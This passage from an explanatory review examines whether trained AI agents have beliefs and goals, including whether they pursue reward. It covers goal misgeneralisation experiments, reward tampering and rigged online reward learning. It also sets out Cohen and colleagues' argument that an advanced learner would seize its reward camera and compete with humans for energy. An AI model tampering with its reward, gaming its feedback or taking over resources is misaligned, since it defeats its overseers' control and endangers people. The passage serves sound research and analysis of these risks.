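Two papers relax the assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to less general agents and to agents that choose partly at random, though an observer can recover only a less accurate model from the random ones. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, requires an agent to do well only on average over a set of goals, so the agent may fail badly at a few of them.

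Nayebi treats each either-or goal as a bet. Suppose one side wins with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2. An agent that picks the wrong side with probability w wins with probability 0.8 − 0.6w, so it falls short of the best possible success rate by a fraction 0.6w/0.8 = 0.75w. If that shortfall is 7.5%, the agent picks the wrong side 10% of the time. If the probabilities are 0.51 and 0.49, an agent that always picks the wrong side falls short by only about 4%. Good performance therefore shows that an agent can distinguish options whose probabilities differ a lot, but it is little evidence of whether the agent can distinguish options with similar probabilities.

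Nayebi also shows that an agent can perform perfectly on all these goals without the knowledge needed to answer questions in hindsight, such as whether a pass would have worked when the shot failed.

### Why a good model doesn't reveal the goal

These theorems support the idea that robustly successful agents meet something like Heyes and Dickinson's belief criterion. An agent that reliably succeeds at new goals with many steps must have the information that a belief about its actions' effects would contain, even if nobody gave it an explicit model and it never searches ahead. DQN isn't a counterexample, because it learned one game at a time and couldn't take on new goals on request.

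Information in an agent's policy isn't quite the same as a belief. Richens and colleagues prove that an observer could extract a model from the policy, but they add that this doesn't show the agent uses a model to plan. The extracted model describes the real environment, and it matches the agent's own view only because the agent succeeds. Their method also works on an agent that acts nearly optimally according to its own model of the world, which may be wrong. The observer then recovers that model, including its mistakes, though this assumes from the start that the agent has one.

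The theorems give no comparable support for attributing a particular goal to an agent. In Richens and Everitt's proof, the observer already knows what counts as success, and in the later proofs, the observer gives the agent a series of goals. Richens and Everitt also prove that a correct causal model is enough to find the best policy for any goal that depends on the variables in the model. The honest player and the bribed player from the earlier example could therefore have the same model. Similarly, a mouse that wants cheese and a mouse that avoids it would both switch doors at q = 0.625, but in opposite directions.

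### When the agent's model may be wrong

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) works out how much an observer can predict about an agent's behaviour in new conditions after watching it only in familiar ones. The paper assumes that the agent's beliefs about the effects of its actions were correct in training. Outside those conditions, the agent's model of the environment may be wrong in ways that training never tested.

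Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. Blood pressure also affects recovery, and 40% of patients in the training data had the same blood pressure level, called level 1. Among them, everyone who got treatment 1 recovered, but only half of those who got treatment 0 did. Now the AI has to treat patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure at level 1. Treatment 1 may not be the better choice, because the data don't show how the other 60% of patients would respond if a drug put them at level 1.

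Bellot and colleagues give two models that fit the data equally well. In the first, treatment 1 cures 80% of patients who take the drug and treatment 0 cures 20%. In the second, treatment 1 cures 40% and treatment 0 cures 80%. The AI might have learned either model, so an observer can't predict which treatment it will choose, even though the goal is the same in both. From the data, the observer can conclude only that the AI's estimate of treatment 1's advantage lies between −0.4 and 0.8.

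Sometimes the observer can be sure what the AI would choose. If 90% of patients had been at level 1 in training, with the same recovery rates at that level, the worst case for treatment 1 is that it cures none of the other 10% while treatment 0 cures all of them. Under the drug, treatment 1 would therefore cure at least 90% of patients and treatment 0 at most 45% + 10% = 55%, so the observer could be sure that the AI would choose treatment 1. With these recovery rates, the same is true whenever more than two-thirds of patients were already at level 1. Watching the agent in several different environments also narrows the range.

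If the agent learns that something about blood pressure has changed but not what, the observer can't rule out any decision, however much data there is, because the agent could imagine a change that favours either treatment.

So far the observer has known the AI's goal. If the AI might be pursuing something else, and the observer doesn't know how that relates to recovery, the observer again can't rule anything out from its past behaviour. Knowing a little about the relationship helps a little. Suppose that whenever a patient recovers by the official measure, there is at least a 90% chance that they have also recovered by the AI's own measure. The AI's estimate of the advantage of treatment 1 then lies between −0.64 and 0.82. This range is slightly wider than the one for a known goal, and the AI could still choose either treatment.

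### What makes a test count

A mouse that keeps opening door A after the cheese has moved to door B may not know about the move, so the experimenter should let it watch the cheese being moved. The mouse will then go to B if it wants the cheese and to A if it wants to avoid it. Its original choice of A could not distinguish these desires, because the experimenter did not know where the mouse believed the cheese was.

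The experimenter should also check separately that the mouse knows the cheese has moved. One way is to make the mouse thirsty and give it water whenever it touches a panel on the same side as the cheese. If it touches the correct panel straight after seeing the cheese move, it knows where the cheese is. Because nobody doubts that a thirsty mouse wants water, this test establishes what the mouse believes, and the experimenter can then use that belief to investigate the goal that is in doubt.

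To find out what the mouse wanted before the change, it is better to tell the mouse about the change than to let it learn by trial and error. A mouse that learns online can discover the change through its own interventions, but the rewards it gets along the way also update its policy, and perhaps its goal. Freezing the policy avoids that problem, but the mouse may then be unable to notice some changes, such as the ice getting more slippery. Its failure to adapt to those changes isn't evidence of whether it wants the cheese.

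An agent can also notice a change but lack the ability to deal with it. Arghal and colleagues found that a language model crossing a grid made more wrong moves as the grid got larger and had more obstacles, although it was always told to reach the same kind of square. An experimenter can check for this by first giving the agent an equally difficult task with an explicit goal. If the agent fails that task, its failure in the main test is not evidence about its goal.

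The change must also be one to which agents with different candidate goals would respond differently. Moving the cheese can show whether an agent wants the cheese or wants to avoid it, but not whether it wants to eat the cheese or carry it away. An agent that can notice the change may also notice that it is in an experiment. If it cares what the experimenter will do with the result, its choice of door may depend on that instead of on the cheese.

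## Whether trained agents pursue the reward

If reinforcement learning gives an agent a goal, the obvious candidate is the reward. A robot mouse that always got cheese and reward together during training may want the cheese, or it may want the reward.

People often merge the claim that a reward can express any goal with the claim that a learner's goal is to get whatever reward its trainers give it. The reward hypothesis, which Abel and Ho credit to Richard Sutton, is only the first claim. Concluding from the four-step argument that the learner's goal is reward requires the second.

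### What a reward can express

An owner might want a robot to turn the same way in two rooms, but no reward for single turns can express that goal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) works out which goals a reward can express. The goal's ranking of possible futures has to meet five conditions. Four are the axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern, which economists use to define rational choice between gambles. One of these axioms forbids preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.

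The fifth condition, temporal γ-indifference, concerns what happens when the same step t comes before either of two futures, A and B. If V is how good a future is, the condition amounts to

V(t, then A) − V(t, then B) = γ(V(A) − V(B))

γ is the discount factor, which may differ from step to step but is never negative. An earlier step can therefore change how much better one future is than another, but not which one is better. The robot owner's preferences break this rule, because the better turn in the second room is whichever one the robot took in the first.

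An engineer can avoid this problem by giving the robot a memory. If its state in the second room includes the turn it took in the first, a reward of 1 for matching turns expresses what the owner wants. So the theorem limits what trainers can ask for with a given description of the situation. It doesn't settle whether a learner trained on a reward ends up wanting that reward.

### What reward does to a policy

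Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that it generally won't. In many methods, the network that chooses actions receives only observations as input, and the reward appears only in the rule that updates it. A simple version of that rule is

change in weights = α × G × ∇ log π(a | s)

π(a | s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in situation s, and ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction to move the weights to make that action more likely. G is the total reward that followed, and α scales the step. Reward determines how far the weights move, but the rule does not require the network to represent reward.

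Turner gives the example of an agent rewarded for picking up trash. Each reward strengthens whatever in the network led to the pick-up, such as recognising trash and moving towards it. In Turner's phrase, reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent". Such an agent would go on collecting trash. It might ignore a switch that delivers reward directly, because updates strengthen only what the agent has done, and it may never have pressed the switch.

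Turner also denies that reward expresses how good an outcome is. This need not contradict Abel and Ho's view that a reward's meaning lies in how it ranks policies, because a trainer can use a number to rank policies while the algorithm uses the same number only to adjust weights.

The argument shows that reward need not become the agent's aim, but not that it won't. A network may learn to represent reward if doing so helps it choose well. Some designs also calculate reward explicitly. R-Max, the method that fills in a table of rewards and looks ahead, chooses the right-hand door because it predicts more reward there. It is hard to deny that such a system's choice aims at predicted reward.

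Turner's claim is also only that agents won't value reward "intrinsically and primarily". An agent that wants to collect trash might still seize control of its reward to stop later updates from changing what it wants. So an agent taking over its reward switch doesn't show that it wanted reward for its own sake.

### A learner that tests where its reward comes from

In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue that a sufficiently advanced learner's own experiments would lead it to pursue the reward signal. On their account, the learner's interventions help determine its goal.

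Cohen and Hutter explain the idea in *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, published in The Conversation, with the example of a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera reads the number, and the agent receives it as reward. So far, every reward has matched both the number on the box and the number the camera read, so the agent can't tell from this record which of the two it should try to raise.

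The agent can test whether rewards always match the number on the box by putting a piece of paper with a 1 on it between the box and the camera. If the box shows 0.6, the camera reads 1 and the agent gets a reward of 1, so it learns that rewards don't always match the box. No experiment could similarly count against the idea that the reward is whatever the camera reads, because every reward reaches the agent through the camera. This is why Cohen and colleagues say that no observation can refute the idea that sending the reward was itself the goal.

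Cohen lists the argument's six assumptions in a later essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*. In plain words, they are:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about its environment, including the source of its reward, at least as well as a person would.
2. It understands what learning costs and what it is worth, and acts rationally on that understanding.
3. It has no large built-in bias against the camera hypothesis.
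4. It can test the two hypotheses at little cost.
5. If no theoretical argument rules out some achievement, an agent with enough actions to choose from can probably manage it.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a less capable one at any game that it is possible to win.

Under the first four assumptions, the agent would put the paper in front of the camera and then care about what the camera sees. The last two make this dangerous, because more energy could always make the camera a little safer from asteroids or meddling humans, so the agent would compete with people for all available energy and win.

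The second and fourth assumptions depend on how far ahead the agent looks. Suppose it gives the camera hypothesis a probability of 0.1 and must give up one turn's reward of 0.6 to run the experiment. If the hypothesis is true, the agent can get 1 instead of 0.6 on every later turn, a gain of 0.4 per turn. With T turns left, the expected gain is 0.1 × 0.4 × T = 0.04T, which exceeds the 0.6 given up if more than 15 turns remain. With 1,000 turns left, the expected gain is 40. An agent that counts only the next five turns' reward would leave the camera alone. Cohen accepts that short-sighted agents cast serious doubt on the fourth assumption, and notes that an agent that has stopped learning can't run the experiment. The argument therefore applies to agents that keep learning online.

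Cohen also accepts an exception to the third assumption. An agent that has only seen chessboards might be strongly biased towards the hypothesis that reward comes from winning, because a world that is just a chessboard is much simpler to describe than a world containing a computer that simulates one. Agents that work in the real world have to model it anyway, so the camera hypothesis adds little to their description of the world.

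### Would a trained agent be trying to get reward?

Cohen and colleagues analyse an idealised agent that already treats its observations as information about its goal and plans accordingly. Turner doubts that training produces such an agent. Cohen's reply in the essay starts from a system that plays one new video game after another, with 50 attempts at each. To do well, it has to learn what brings reward in each game and then do more of it, which Cohen calls deliberately optimising reward. Cohen argues that once the system has found that this strategy works in games, it would consider it elsewhere too.

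This is a good argument that a very general learner must use reward as evidence of what counts as success. But a person who learns a game from its score can try hard to raise the score without wanting to edit the computer's memory. To extend the argument from the games to the camera, Cohen must also show that the system would prefer the signal to the game once it could tell them apart, and the example doesn't show that.

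Turner also points out that humans don't spend their lives maximising the brain's reward signals. Cohen answers that people aren't pure reinforcement learners because they have inborn drives, such as attraction to others before any romantic experience could have taught it. Turner could reply that inborn drives may work partly through inborn rewards. Either way, the comparison with humans gives both sides only limited evidence about artificial learners.

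An experiment on rats fits both Cohen's account and Turner's. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes ways for a learner to interfere with the program that computes its reward, and cites the experiment as a similar real case. In 1954, Olds and Milner put electrodes in the "pleasure center" of rats' brains, and the rats would press a lever again and again to stimulate themselves. The experimenters had intervened on how reward arrived, and they ruled out that the rats were pressing for food or water. This makes the rats look like better evidence for Cohen, but Turner's account predicts the same behaviour. Each press brought stimulation, which strengthened pressing, whether or not the rat represented the stimulation as a goal.

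### Learning what the goal is

The agent with the camera experiments to find out which of two things already determines its reward. *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies learners whose actions help determine what their reward will be. This issue arises when people give feedback while a system is running, because the system can then influence the feedback.

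Armstrong and colleagues give the example of a child who asks a parent which career to aim for and accepts the first answer. A banker's life is worth 10 by a banker's standards, while a doctor's life is worth only 1 by a doctor's standards. If the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose a goal by choosing whom to ask, and the process is called riggable. If both parents would give the same answer, asking only reveals a fact about the world, and the process is called uninfluenceable.

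A riggable process can make an agent act against every goal it might end up with. Suppose asking the mother reduces the reward by 1 whichever career the child takes up. Asking the father would then be better by both a banker's and a doctor's standards. But the child asks the mother, because it expects 10 − 1 = 9 from asking her and only 1 from asking the father.

In a middle case, the agent can't make either goal more likely but can still interfere. A coin toss decides whether an agent plays White or Black at chess, and the agent gets a reward if its side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards, so that it is rewarded if its opponent wins. Whether or not it swaps, it has a one-half chance of being rewarded for a White win. It swaps because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

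The researchers tested Q-learning on a grid of 12 squares, with money in one square, a stethoscope in another and a parent in each of two more. Every turn reduced the reward by 0.1. In one version, both parents would say "doctor" if asked. The learner's rewards were calculated as if each career were equally likely until it asked, so going straight for the money had an expected reward of 10/2 − 0.1 = 4.9, while asking first gave at most 0.7. It learned not to ask, and its reward was −0.1 by the standard its parents would have given it.

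In another version, the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". The learner knew what the mother would say, but only hearing her answer would make banking its goal, so it walked to her and back before collecting the money and earned 9.5. A second learner's goal was whatever the mother would say if it went to her, so it didn't need to ask and earned 9.9. Armstrong and colleagues propose this kind of goal as a general remedy. For example, if an agent's goal is to follow whatever instruction an envelope would have contained had nobody switched the agent on, it can't change that goal by rewriting the instruction.

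The researchers changed the parents' answers, which ruled out the idea that the first learner was simply trying to discover the right career. A plainer explanation is that Q-learning maximised the number it received, and in this set-up that number depended on whom it asked. The experiments illustrate the definitions and show that when a learner can affect its feedback, its interventions may help to create the goal as well as serve it. They don't show that larger systems would represent or manipulate their goals this way.

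### Coins and cheese

Researchers have mostly tested trained agents on the simpler question of whether they learned the goal that the reward was meant to teach. When an agent competently pursues some other goal in new situations, this is called goal misgeneralisation. Langosco and colleagues ran the best-known early experiments in 2022, using CoinRun, the game in which Ward and colleagues later tested intention. Their agent, too, had always found the coin at the far right in training. Once the researchers moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level, though it still dodged obstacles skilfully. Moving the coin in just 2% of the training levels made the agent miss it much less often.

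The researchers moved the coin, which ruled it out as the first agent's goal but didn't rule out reward. An agent that wanted reward and believed it came from reaching the end would also have run past the coin. A simpler explanation is that the agent followed a rule like "keep right and avoid obstacles", which would have earned full reward in training without any belief or goal.

In 2023, Turner and other colleagues looked inside a network from the same line of work. It had learned to steer a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese, which during training was always in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes to the corner. A layer in the middle of the network had 128 channels, each a grid of numbers laid out roughly like the maze, and the researchers found that eleven of them tracked the position of the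 cheese. By changing a single number in one of these eleven, they could often send the mouse to a different square, though this worked less well for squares far from its usual route to the corner.

In this experiment, the researchers changed the network's internal activity while keeping the picture of the maze the same. The mouse's destination depended partly on a position recorded inside the network, which rules out a fixed habit of going up and right. This also gives some support to the claim that the network had a target that affected its behaviour. But the target could be no more than the output of a cheese detector that draws the mouse towards whatever sets it off, and a network can represent cheese without representing reward.

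### Goals that survive later training

A larger experiment tests how an agent's whole training affects what it pursues. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to reach an object in eight-by-eight-square mazes. Each agent saw the maze as an image. It got a reward of 1 for reaching the object, lost 0.1 for each move that didn't reach it and had at most 200 moves.

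The object could be a cross, a diamond, a plus or a ring, and it could be black, red or blue, which makes 12 possible goals. The researchers trained one agent on each goal. They then made eight copies of each agent and trained one copy on each of the eight red or black objects, which added 96 agents for a total of 108. Each stage of training lasted three million moves.

To test the agents, the researchers put two objects in a maze and recorded which one the agent reached first. They added a new colour and two new shapes, which made 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. Every agent played 100 mazes with each pair. Nothing in the training determined what an agent should do when it had a choice, so it might have behaved erratically.

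Brown and Young checked for consistency by giving each object a score for each agent. The difference between two scores determines how likely the agent is to choose one object over the other:

P(A rather than B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If this formula holds, an agent that prefers A to B by odds of 3 to 1, and B to C by 2 to 1, should prefer A to C by 6 to 1, choosing A about 86% of the time. The researchers fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the agent's favourite in the rest. The predictions were right 89.73% of the time. That figure is an average over nearly 300 agents, including others that trained with a distracting second object in the maze, and it excludes pairs between which an agent chose almost evenly.

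Shape usually mattered more than colour, but the balance depended on the shape. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses of any colour to other red objects, while an agent trained on a red diamond preferred red objects. Black, the colour of the maze walls, had the least influence.

Early goals also persisted. After training on a blue diamond and then a red cross, an agent still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, although it hadn't earned any reward from them for three million moves. But when the two goals shared a feature, the agent learned less about the new one. When an agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross, its preference for red grew stronger, and it never valued crosses nearly as much as an agent trained only on the red cross did.

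Brown and Young explain these patterns with a model in which training raises the value of the goal object until it reaches a fixed level. Colour and shape share the increase according to how readily the network learns each. Suppose the level is 1 and all values start at zero. With the numbers Brown and Young fitted to their agents, training on a red cross gives crosses a value of 0.67 and red a value of 0.33. Training on a red diamond gives red 0.56 and diamonds 0.44. If that second agent then trains on a red cross, red already supplies much of the required value, so crosses reach only 0.25, while red rises to 0.75. Diamonds barely change, falling from 0.44 to 0.42, because the agent never meets one in the second stage.

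Psychologists have found a similar effect in animals. A rat that has learned that a light means food learns little about a tone that later accompanies the light.

The model uses 57 numbers for all the agents together, and it correctly predicts 87.71% of their clear preferences from their training alone. A version using only the last stage of training gets 77.28%. A version given both stages but not their order gets 87.10%, so the order made little difference overall, although it had a large effect when the goals shared a feature.

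The researchers intervened on the agents' training and on the objects in the test mazes. They found that an agent can pursue goals other than the one it was most recently trained on. This is a problem for inferring an agent's goal from its current reward, since two agents with the same current reward can pursue different goals.

Attraction to visual features is still enough to explain the agents' choices. A similar scoring would fit an insect that flies to the brighter of two lamps. The agents could find their way around walls, but the researchers never changed what happened when an agent reached an object, so the preferences may not depend on any expected result. Brown and Young used one kind of network and one learning method, and trained each agent only once. They attribute the preference for shape to the kind of network. Langosco and colleagues had found the opposite preference in one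 of their mazes, where an agent trained on a yellow object chose another yellow object over a red one of the original shape.

### Language-model agents

Experimenters can tell a language model what its goal is and then test how well it pursues that goal. The model may still fail because it lacks the ability. Arghal and colleagues report that Everitt and colleagues addressed this in 2025 by measuring goal-directedness relative to a model's abilities. For example, if a model's separate skills should let it succeed at 90% of tasks and it succeeds at 60%, it is using only two-thirds of its ability. Everitt and colleagues found that this measure differs from plain performance and carries over from one task to another. Comparing whole tasks with their parts shows that a poor score isn't due to a lack of the separate skills, but the model may still be bad at combining them.

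Arghal and colleagues had GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, navigate to a goal square one move at a time on grids presented as text. Every move was on a shortest route on open grids, compared with 66.6% of moves on the most maze-like grids. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, which rules out a simple preference for certain directions or corners.

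The researchers then put a locked door in the way and a key elsewhere. The model fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. When they removed the door but left the key, the model picked it up in only 17% of runs. This is close to the test of intention that Ward and colleagues proposed, because removing the door gave the model the open path it had needed the key for. The drop suggests that the model had picked up the key mostly as a means to reach the goal.

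The remaining 17% needs another explanation. When the key was useless, 75% of the model's wrong moves took it closer to the key. When a useless key lay on one of two equally short routes, the model picked it up 67.3% of the time. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. If so, its behaviour resembles that of the agents that still sought blue diamonds after training on something else, though nobody has traced it to a particular stage of the model's training.

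They also examined the model's internal activity to find out whether its wrong moves might be right according to its own representation of the grid. They trained a small separate network, called a probe, to reconstruct the grid from that activity. The probe identified about 70% of squares correctly and usually placed the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions, but it often missed walls. On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were on a shortest route in the reconstructed grid. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 57.9% were right on the reconstructed one.

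Many moves that are wrong on the real grid will count as correct on an inaccurate map by chance, because there are only four possible moves and two of them may be equally good. Such matches are therefore weak evidence that the model often had the right goal and the wrong map. The model's moves also fitted the real grid better than the reconstructed one, which wouldn't be expected if the reconstruction accurately recorded what the model believed.

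A second probe tested whether the model planned its moves in advance. From the activity just before the model gave its answer, the probe predicted the next move correctly 66.49% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. From the activity before the model started reasoning, the probe predicted the next five moves exactly 7.3% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for guessing. So the probe could recover some information about later moves before the model wrote anything, but not much.

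These probes only read the model's activity. The researchers also changed that activity, using activity from grids where the goal or the model's position was different. This affected the model's choices only when they changed all the layers at once, and only at certain places in the text. Changing one layer at the points where the probes had worked had no effect on its choices. The evidence that the maze network's cheese channels control behaviour is therefore stronger than the evidence for anything the probes found in GPT-OSS-20B. The model may hold the information in the map but not use it in that form.

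None of these tests on trained agents offered a known way to get reward without doing the task, so they can't show whether an agent would prefer the reward. The models that Apollo Research and OpenAI found reasoning about rewards and updates provide more relevant evidence, but what a model writes about reward is weaker evidence than a choice between reward and task. An experimenter could offer that choice to a language model in training by instructing it to reach the green square and letting it discover from the scoring program's code that only the blue square earns reward. Its first move would be the most informative, because the reward would start to change the policy after that. The experimenter would also need to check that the model hadn't chosen the blue square because it took the code as a better guide to what its instructions meant.

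## Whether goal-directedness depends on the observer

In tests of trained agents, researchers chose in advance which goals to look for, such as reaching the coin or the end of the level. Other observers might have looked for different goals, or described the same agent as a set of reflexes with no goal. If a description with a goal and one without both fit everything the agent does, it isn't obvious that one is true and the other false.

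### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that a system has beliefs and goals if an observer can reliably predict its behaviour by treating it as though it had them. In what he called the intentional stance, the observer works out what the system ought to believe and want, given its situation, and predicts that it will do what a rational agent with those beliefs and wants would do. Dennett contrasted this with the physical stance, in which the observer predicts from the laws of physics and the system's physical make-up, and the design stance, in which the observer assumes that the system will work as designed.

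In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024), Dylan Xu and Juan-Pablo Rivera take the intentional stance to imply, roughly, that whether a system is a goal-directed agent depends on the observer. Daniel Dennett's own view was milder. In his 1991 essay "Real Patterns", he argued that a pattern is real if it allows a shorter description of the data than an item-by-item list, whether or not anyone has noticed it. In one of his examples, Martians who can predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers from physics alone still miss something if they don't see that quite different movements would have placed the same order. Observers choose whether to look for such a pattern, but they don't create it. Dennett also accepted that two observers might find different patterns in the same behaviour, with no deeper fact to settle which of them is right.

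### Agents and devices

In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) turn the choice of stance into a comparison of hypotheses. A device hypothesis gives a rule from inputs to outputs, while an agent hypothesis gives a goal and assumes that the system usually takes the best action for reaching it. Newton's laws explain why a falling stone's path is a parabola, but "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't. A thermostat is a borderline case because a rule and a goal are about equally simple. AlphaGo's policy network can choose strong moves without searching ahead. Describing it as a device would take a huge list of numbers, but "it wants to win at Go" is short.

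The observer starts by giving each kind of hypothesis a probability of one half, then applies Bayes' rule:

P(agent | behaviour) = L(agent) / (L(agent) + L(device))

L(agent) is the probability that the agent hypotheses together give to the observed behaviour, and L(device) is the same for the device hypotheses.

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle that moved around a grid containing four coloured balloons. The agent hypotheses were that it was heading for one of the balloons, and the device hypotheses were that each move depended only on its last move and what was directly in front of it. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent hypotheses made its moves about 940 times as probable as the device hypotheses did, so the probability that it was an agent was about 99.9%. When it ran in circles for 25 steps, the device hypotheses were favoured by a factor of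 more than 200 million. A triangle that took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away was still classified as an agent.

Whether a system counts as goal-directed depends on which hypotheses the observer considers. In one run, the triangle set off towards one balloon and then turned towards another. When the observer assumed that agents never change their goals, the device hypotheses fitted these moves about a trillion times better than the agent hypotheses. When the observer allowed agents to change goals, the agent hypotheses fitted hundreds of trillions of times better than the device hypotheses.

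Whether a system counts as goal-directed also depends on how much the observer can compute. A long enough device description can contain a program that turns goals into actions. An observer who ignores computing time can therefore redescribe any agent as a device by adding a fixed length to the description, however long the observation lasts. Orseau and colleagues consider penalising slow programs. But if the penalty leaves out the time agent hypotheses spend planning, everything may look like an agent, so they suggest penalising complicated goals more heavily.

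*Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) questions whether anyone can separate agents from non-agents in this way, even in principle, because there are usually many ways to interpret a system as an agent. Its companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024), studies systems that behave as if they were agents. It counts thermostats among these systems, even if sceptics are right that thermostats lack something true agents have.

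### Measuring goals in bits

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask how much better than chance a goal predicts a system's choices. For a given goal, their method has three steps:

1. For each average level of success the system could achieve, find the policy that achieves it and is otherwise as random as possible.
2. From these policies, pick the one that best predicts what the system actually does.
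3. Subtract the score for guessing at random.

Including every level of success allows for systems that pursue a goal badly. Keeping the policies as random as possible ensures that they assume nothing about the system except the goal and how well it does. For a single choice among n options, the measure is the average of

log₂ m(choice) − log₂(1/n)

where m(choice) is the probability that the best-predicting policy gives to the option the system chose.

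Suppose a mouse sees which of two sides the cheese is on and goes towards it with probability r. The best-predicting policy also goes towards the cheese with probability r. If r is 1, the measure is log₂ 1 − log₂ ½ = 1 bit. If r is 0.9, it is 0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1 + 1, or about 0.53 bits. A mouse that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 1 bit, because the measure treats reliable failure like reliable success. MacDermott and colleagues point out that one could give such cases a minus sign.

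The score doesn't change if every reward doubles, and it is always zero for outcomes the system can't affect. Its maximum grows with the number of choices, so ten choices like the mouse's could give up to 10 bits.

If the observer doesn't know the goal, the method searches for the goal that gives the highest score. MacDermott and colleagues tested this on a grid where agents were rewarded for reaching a goal region, using policies that were optimal for that reward. When they enlarged the region from one square to four, the score for the reward fell from 37.8 to 18.9, because more policies would now do well. With the larger region, the search found another goal that scored 35.4. The policy always headed for the nearest squares, so a narrower goal predicted its behaviour better than the reward did.

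### The rock again

Definitions like Orseau and colleagues' rely on a goal giving a compact description of behaviour. Kenton and colleagues, who define agents by how they would adapt, make two criticisms of this approach, one of which is that it fails for very simple systems. If a system makes a single choice between two options, a rule for that choice is already so short that a goal can't give a shorter description.

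The measure in bits avoids this problem by comparing the goal only with chance, so a mouse with one choice can score a full bit. But the rule "go to the side where you see cheese" predicts the mouse's behaviour just as well as the goal does, and a thermostat that always responds correctly also gets the highest score. So the measure can show that a goal predicts behaviour well, but not that it predicts it better than a reflex does.

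Their other criticism is that these definitions depend only on what a system actually does, and may therefore count accidental success as agency. This applies to the measure in bits too. Suppose a rock could have been small, medium or large, and a medium rock happens to block a medium pipe. If the observer treats the rock's size as a choice and a blocked pipe as the goal, the rock gets the maximum score of log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. The measure lets the observer decide what the choices are, so it doesn't exclude this case on the grounds that a rock's size isn't a choice.

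An intervention gives a better answer. If an experimenter fits small, medium and large pipes equally often, the medium rock is the right size a third of the time, no more often than a rock of random size, so its score falls to zero. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their measure covers only the conditions under which someone observes the system, and they leave a version that uses interventions to future work.

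They also find a weakness in Kenton and colleagues' method, which is that its result depends on which variables the modeller treats as events and which as the lasting rules behind them. The method finds an agent if the side the cheese is on is treated as a rule to which the mouse can adapt, but not if it is treated as an ordinary event that the mouse sees, although the causal structure is essentially the same. The measure in bits gives the same score either way.

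### Does every part of agency need a frame?

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that any judgement about agency depends on the observer's choices. They use a definition in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal and adapts its behaviour to reach it. They say that assessing each property requires the observer to make a choice that the system itself doesn't settle. Together, the four choices make up a reference frame.

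Abel and colleagues illustrate the choice of boundary with an example from the physicist Niels Bohr, in which a stick can count as part of the person holding it or as part of the surroundings. Similarly, one can draw the boundary of a learner around its whole neural network or only around the last few layers. The choice affects which policy is best, but this kind of relativity is the easiest to accept, because people who ask about a frozen policy and people who ask about the policy together with its training are asking about different systems and need not disagree. Abel and colleagues expect this reply and say that their argument doesn't rest on the boundary alone.

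A bird flapping its wings differs from a wall falling to a wrecking ball because the bird is the source of its action. An observer needs a causal model to find where an action starts, and Abel and colleagues cite Kenton and colleagues, who acknowledge that the result depends on which variables the model contains.

Kenton and colleagues illustrate this with a blueprint (B) that determines how a thermometer turns out (T), which determines whether its readings are correct (C):

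B → T → C

When the model includes all three variables, the blueprint is a decision and the designer values correct readings. A designer who knew that the temperature scale had changed would draw a different blueprint. The thermometer is neither a decision nor something valued for its own sake.

If the modeller drops the blueprint (B), only the link from thermometer to correctness (T → C) remains. A change of scale still leads to a different thermometer, but the model no longer includes the blueprint that explains why, so the method labels the thermometer a decision. If the modeller instead drops correctness, leaving B → T, the method labels the thermometer as what the designer values.

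Someone with the full model of the thermometer can predict which label the method will give it in each smaller model, so the three labels don't contradict each other. Here, the choice of variables determines how much of the situation each model describes. That choice becomes a more serious problem when nobody has the full model. For example, someone who had never heard of designers might take the second graph to show that thermometers try to be accurate.

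One argument that goal-directedness depends on the observer is that any behaviour fits some goal. A rock's behaviour, for example, fits the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock, so the observer needs a principle for deciding which goals are meaningful. Whether a policy adapts also depends on which changes the observer counts as adaptation, because the policy's output can change with its input while its rule stays the same.

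Abel and colleagues make a good case that judging agency requires choosing a frame of reference, but they are less convincing when they call the choice arbitrary. In physics, speed is also relative to a frame, but exact rules convert measurements between frames, and some quantities are the same in every frame. Abel and colleagues don't offer such rules for agency, and they say they have yet to define a frame mathematically or prove their claim formally. They also leave open how to choose a frame. They mention that Dennett's view suggests choosing the one that predicts or explains best, and if that principle works, the choice isn't arbitrary.

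### Cheese, olives and internal goals

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively from a system's behaviour or its internal workings. In the paper's view, a measurement shows only how well a formal model fits a system.

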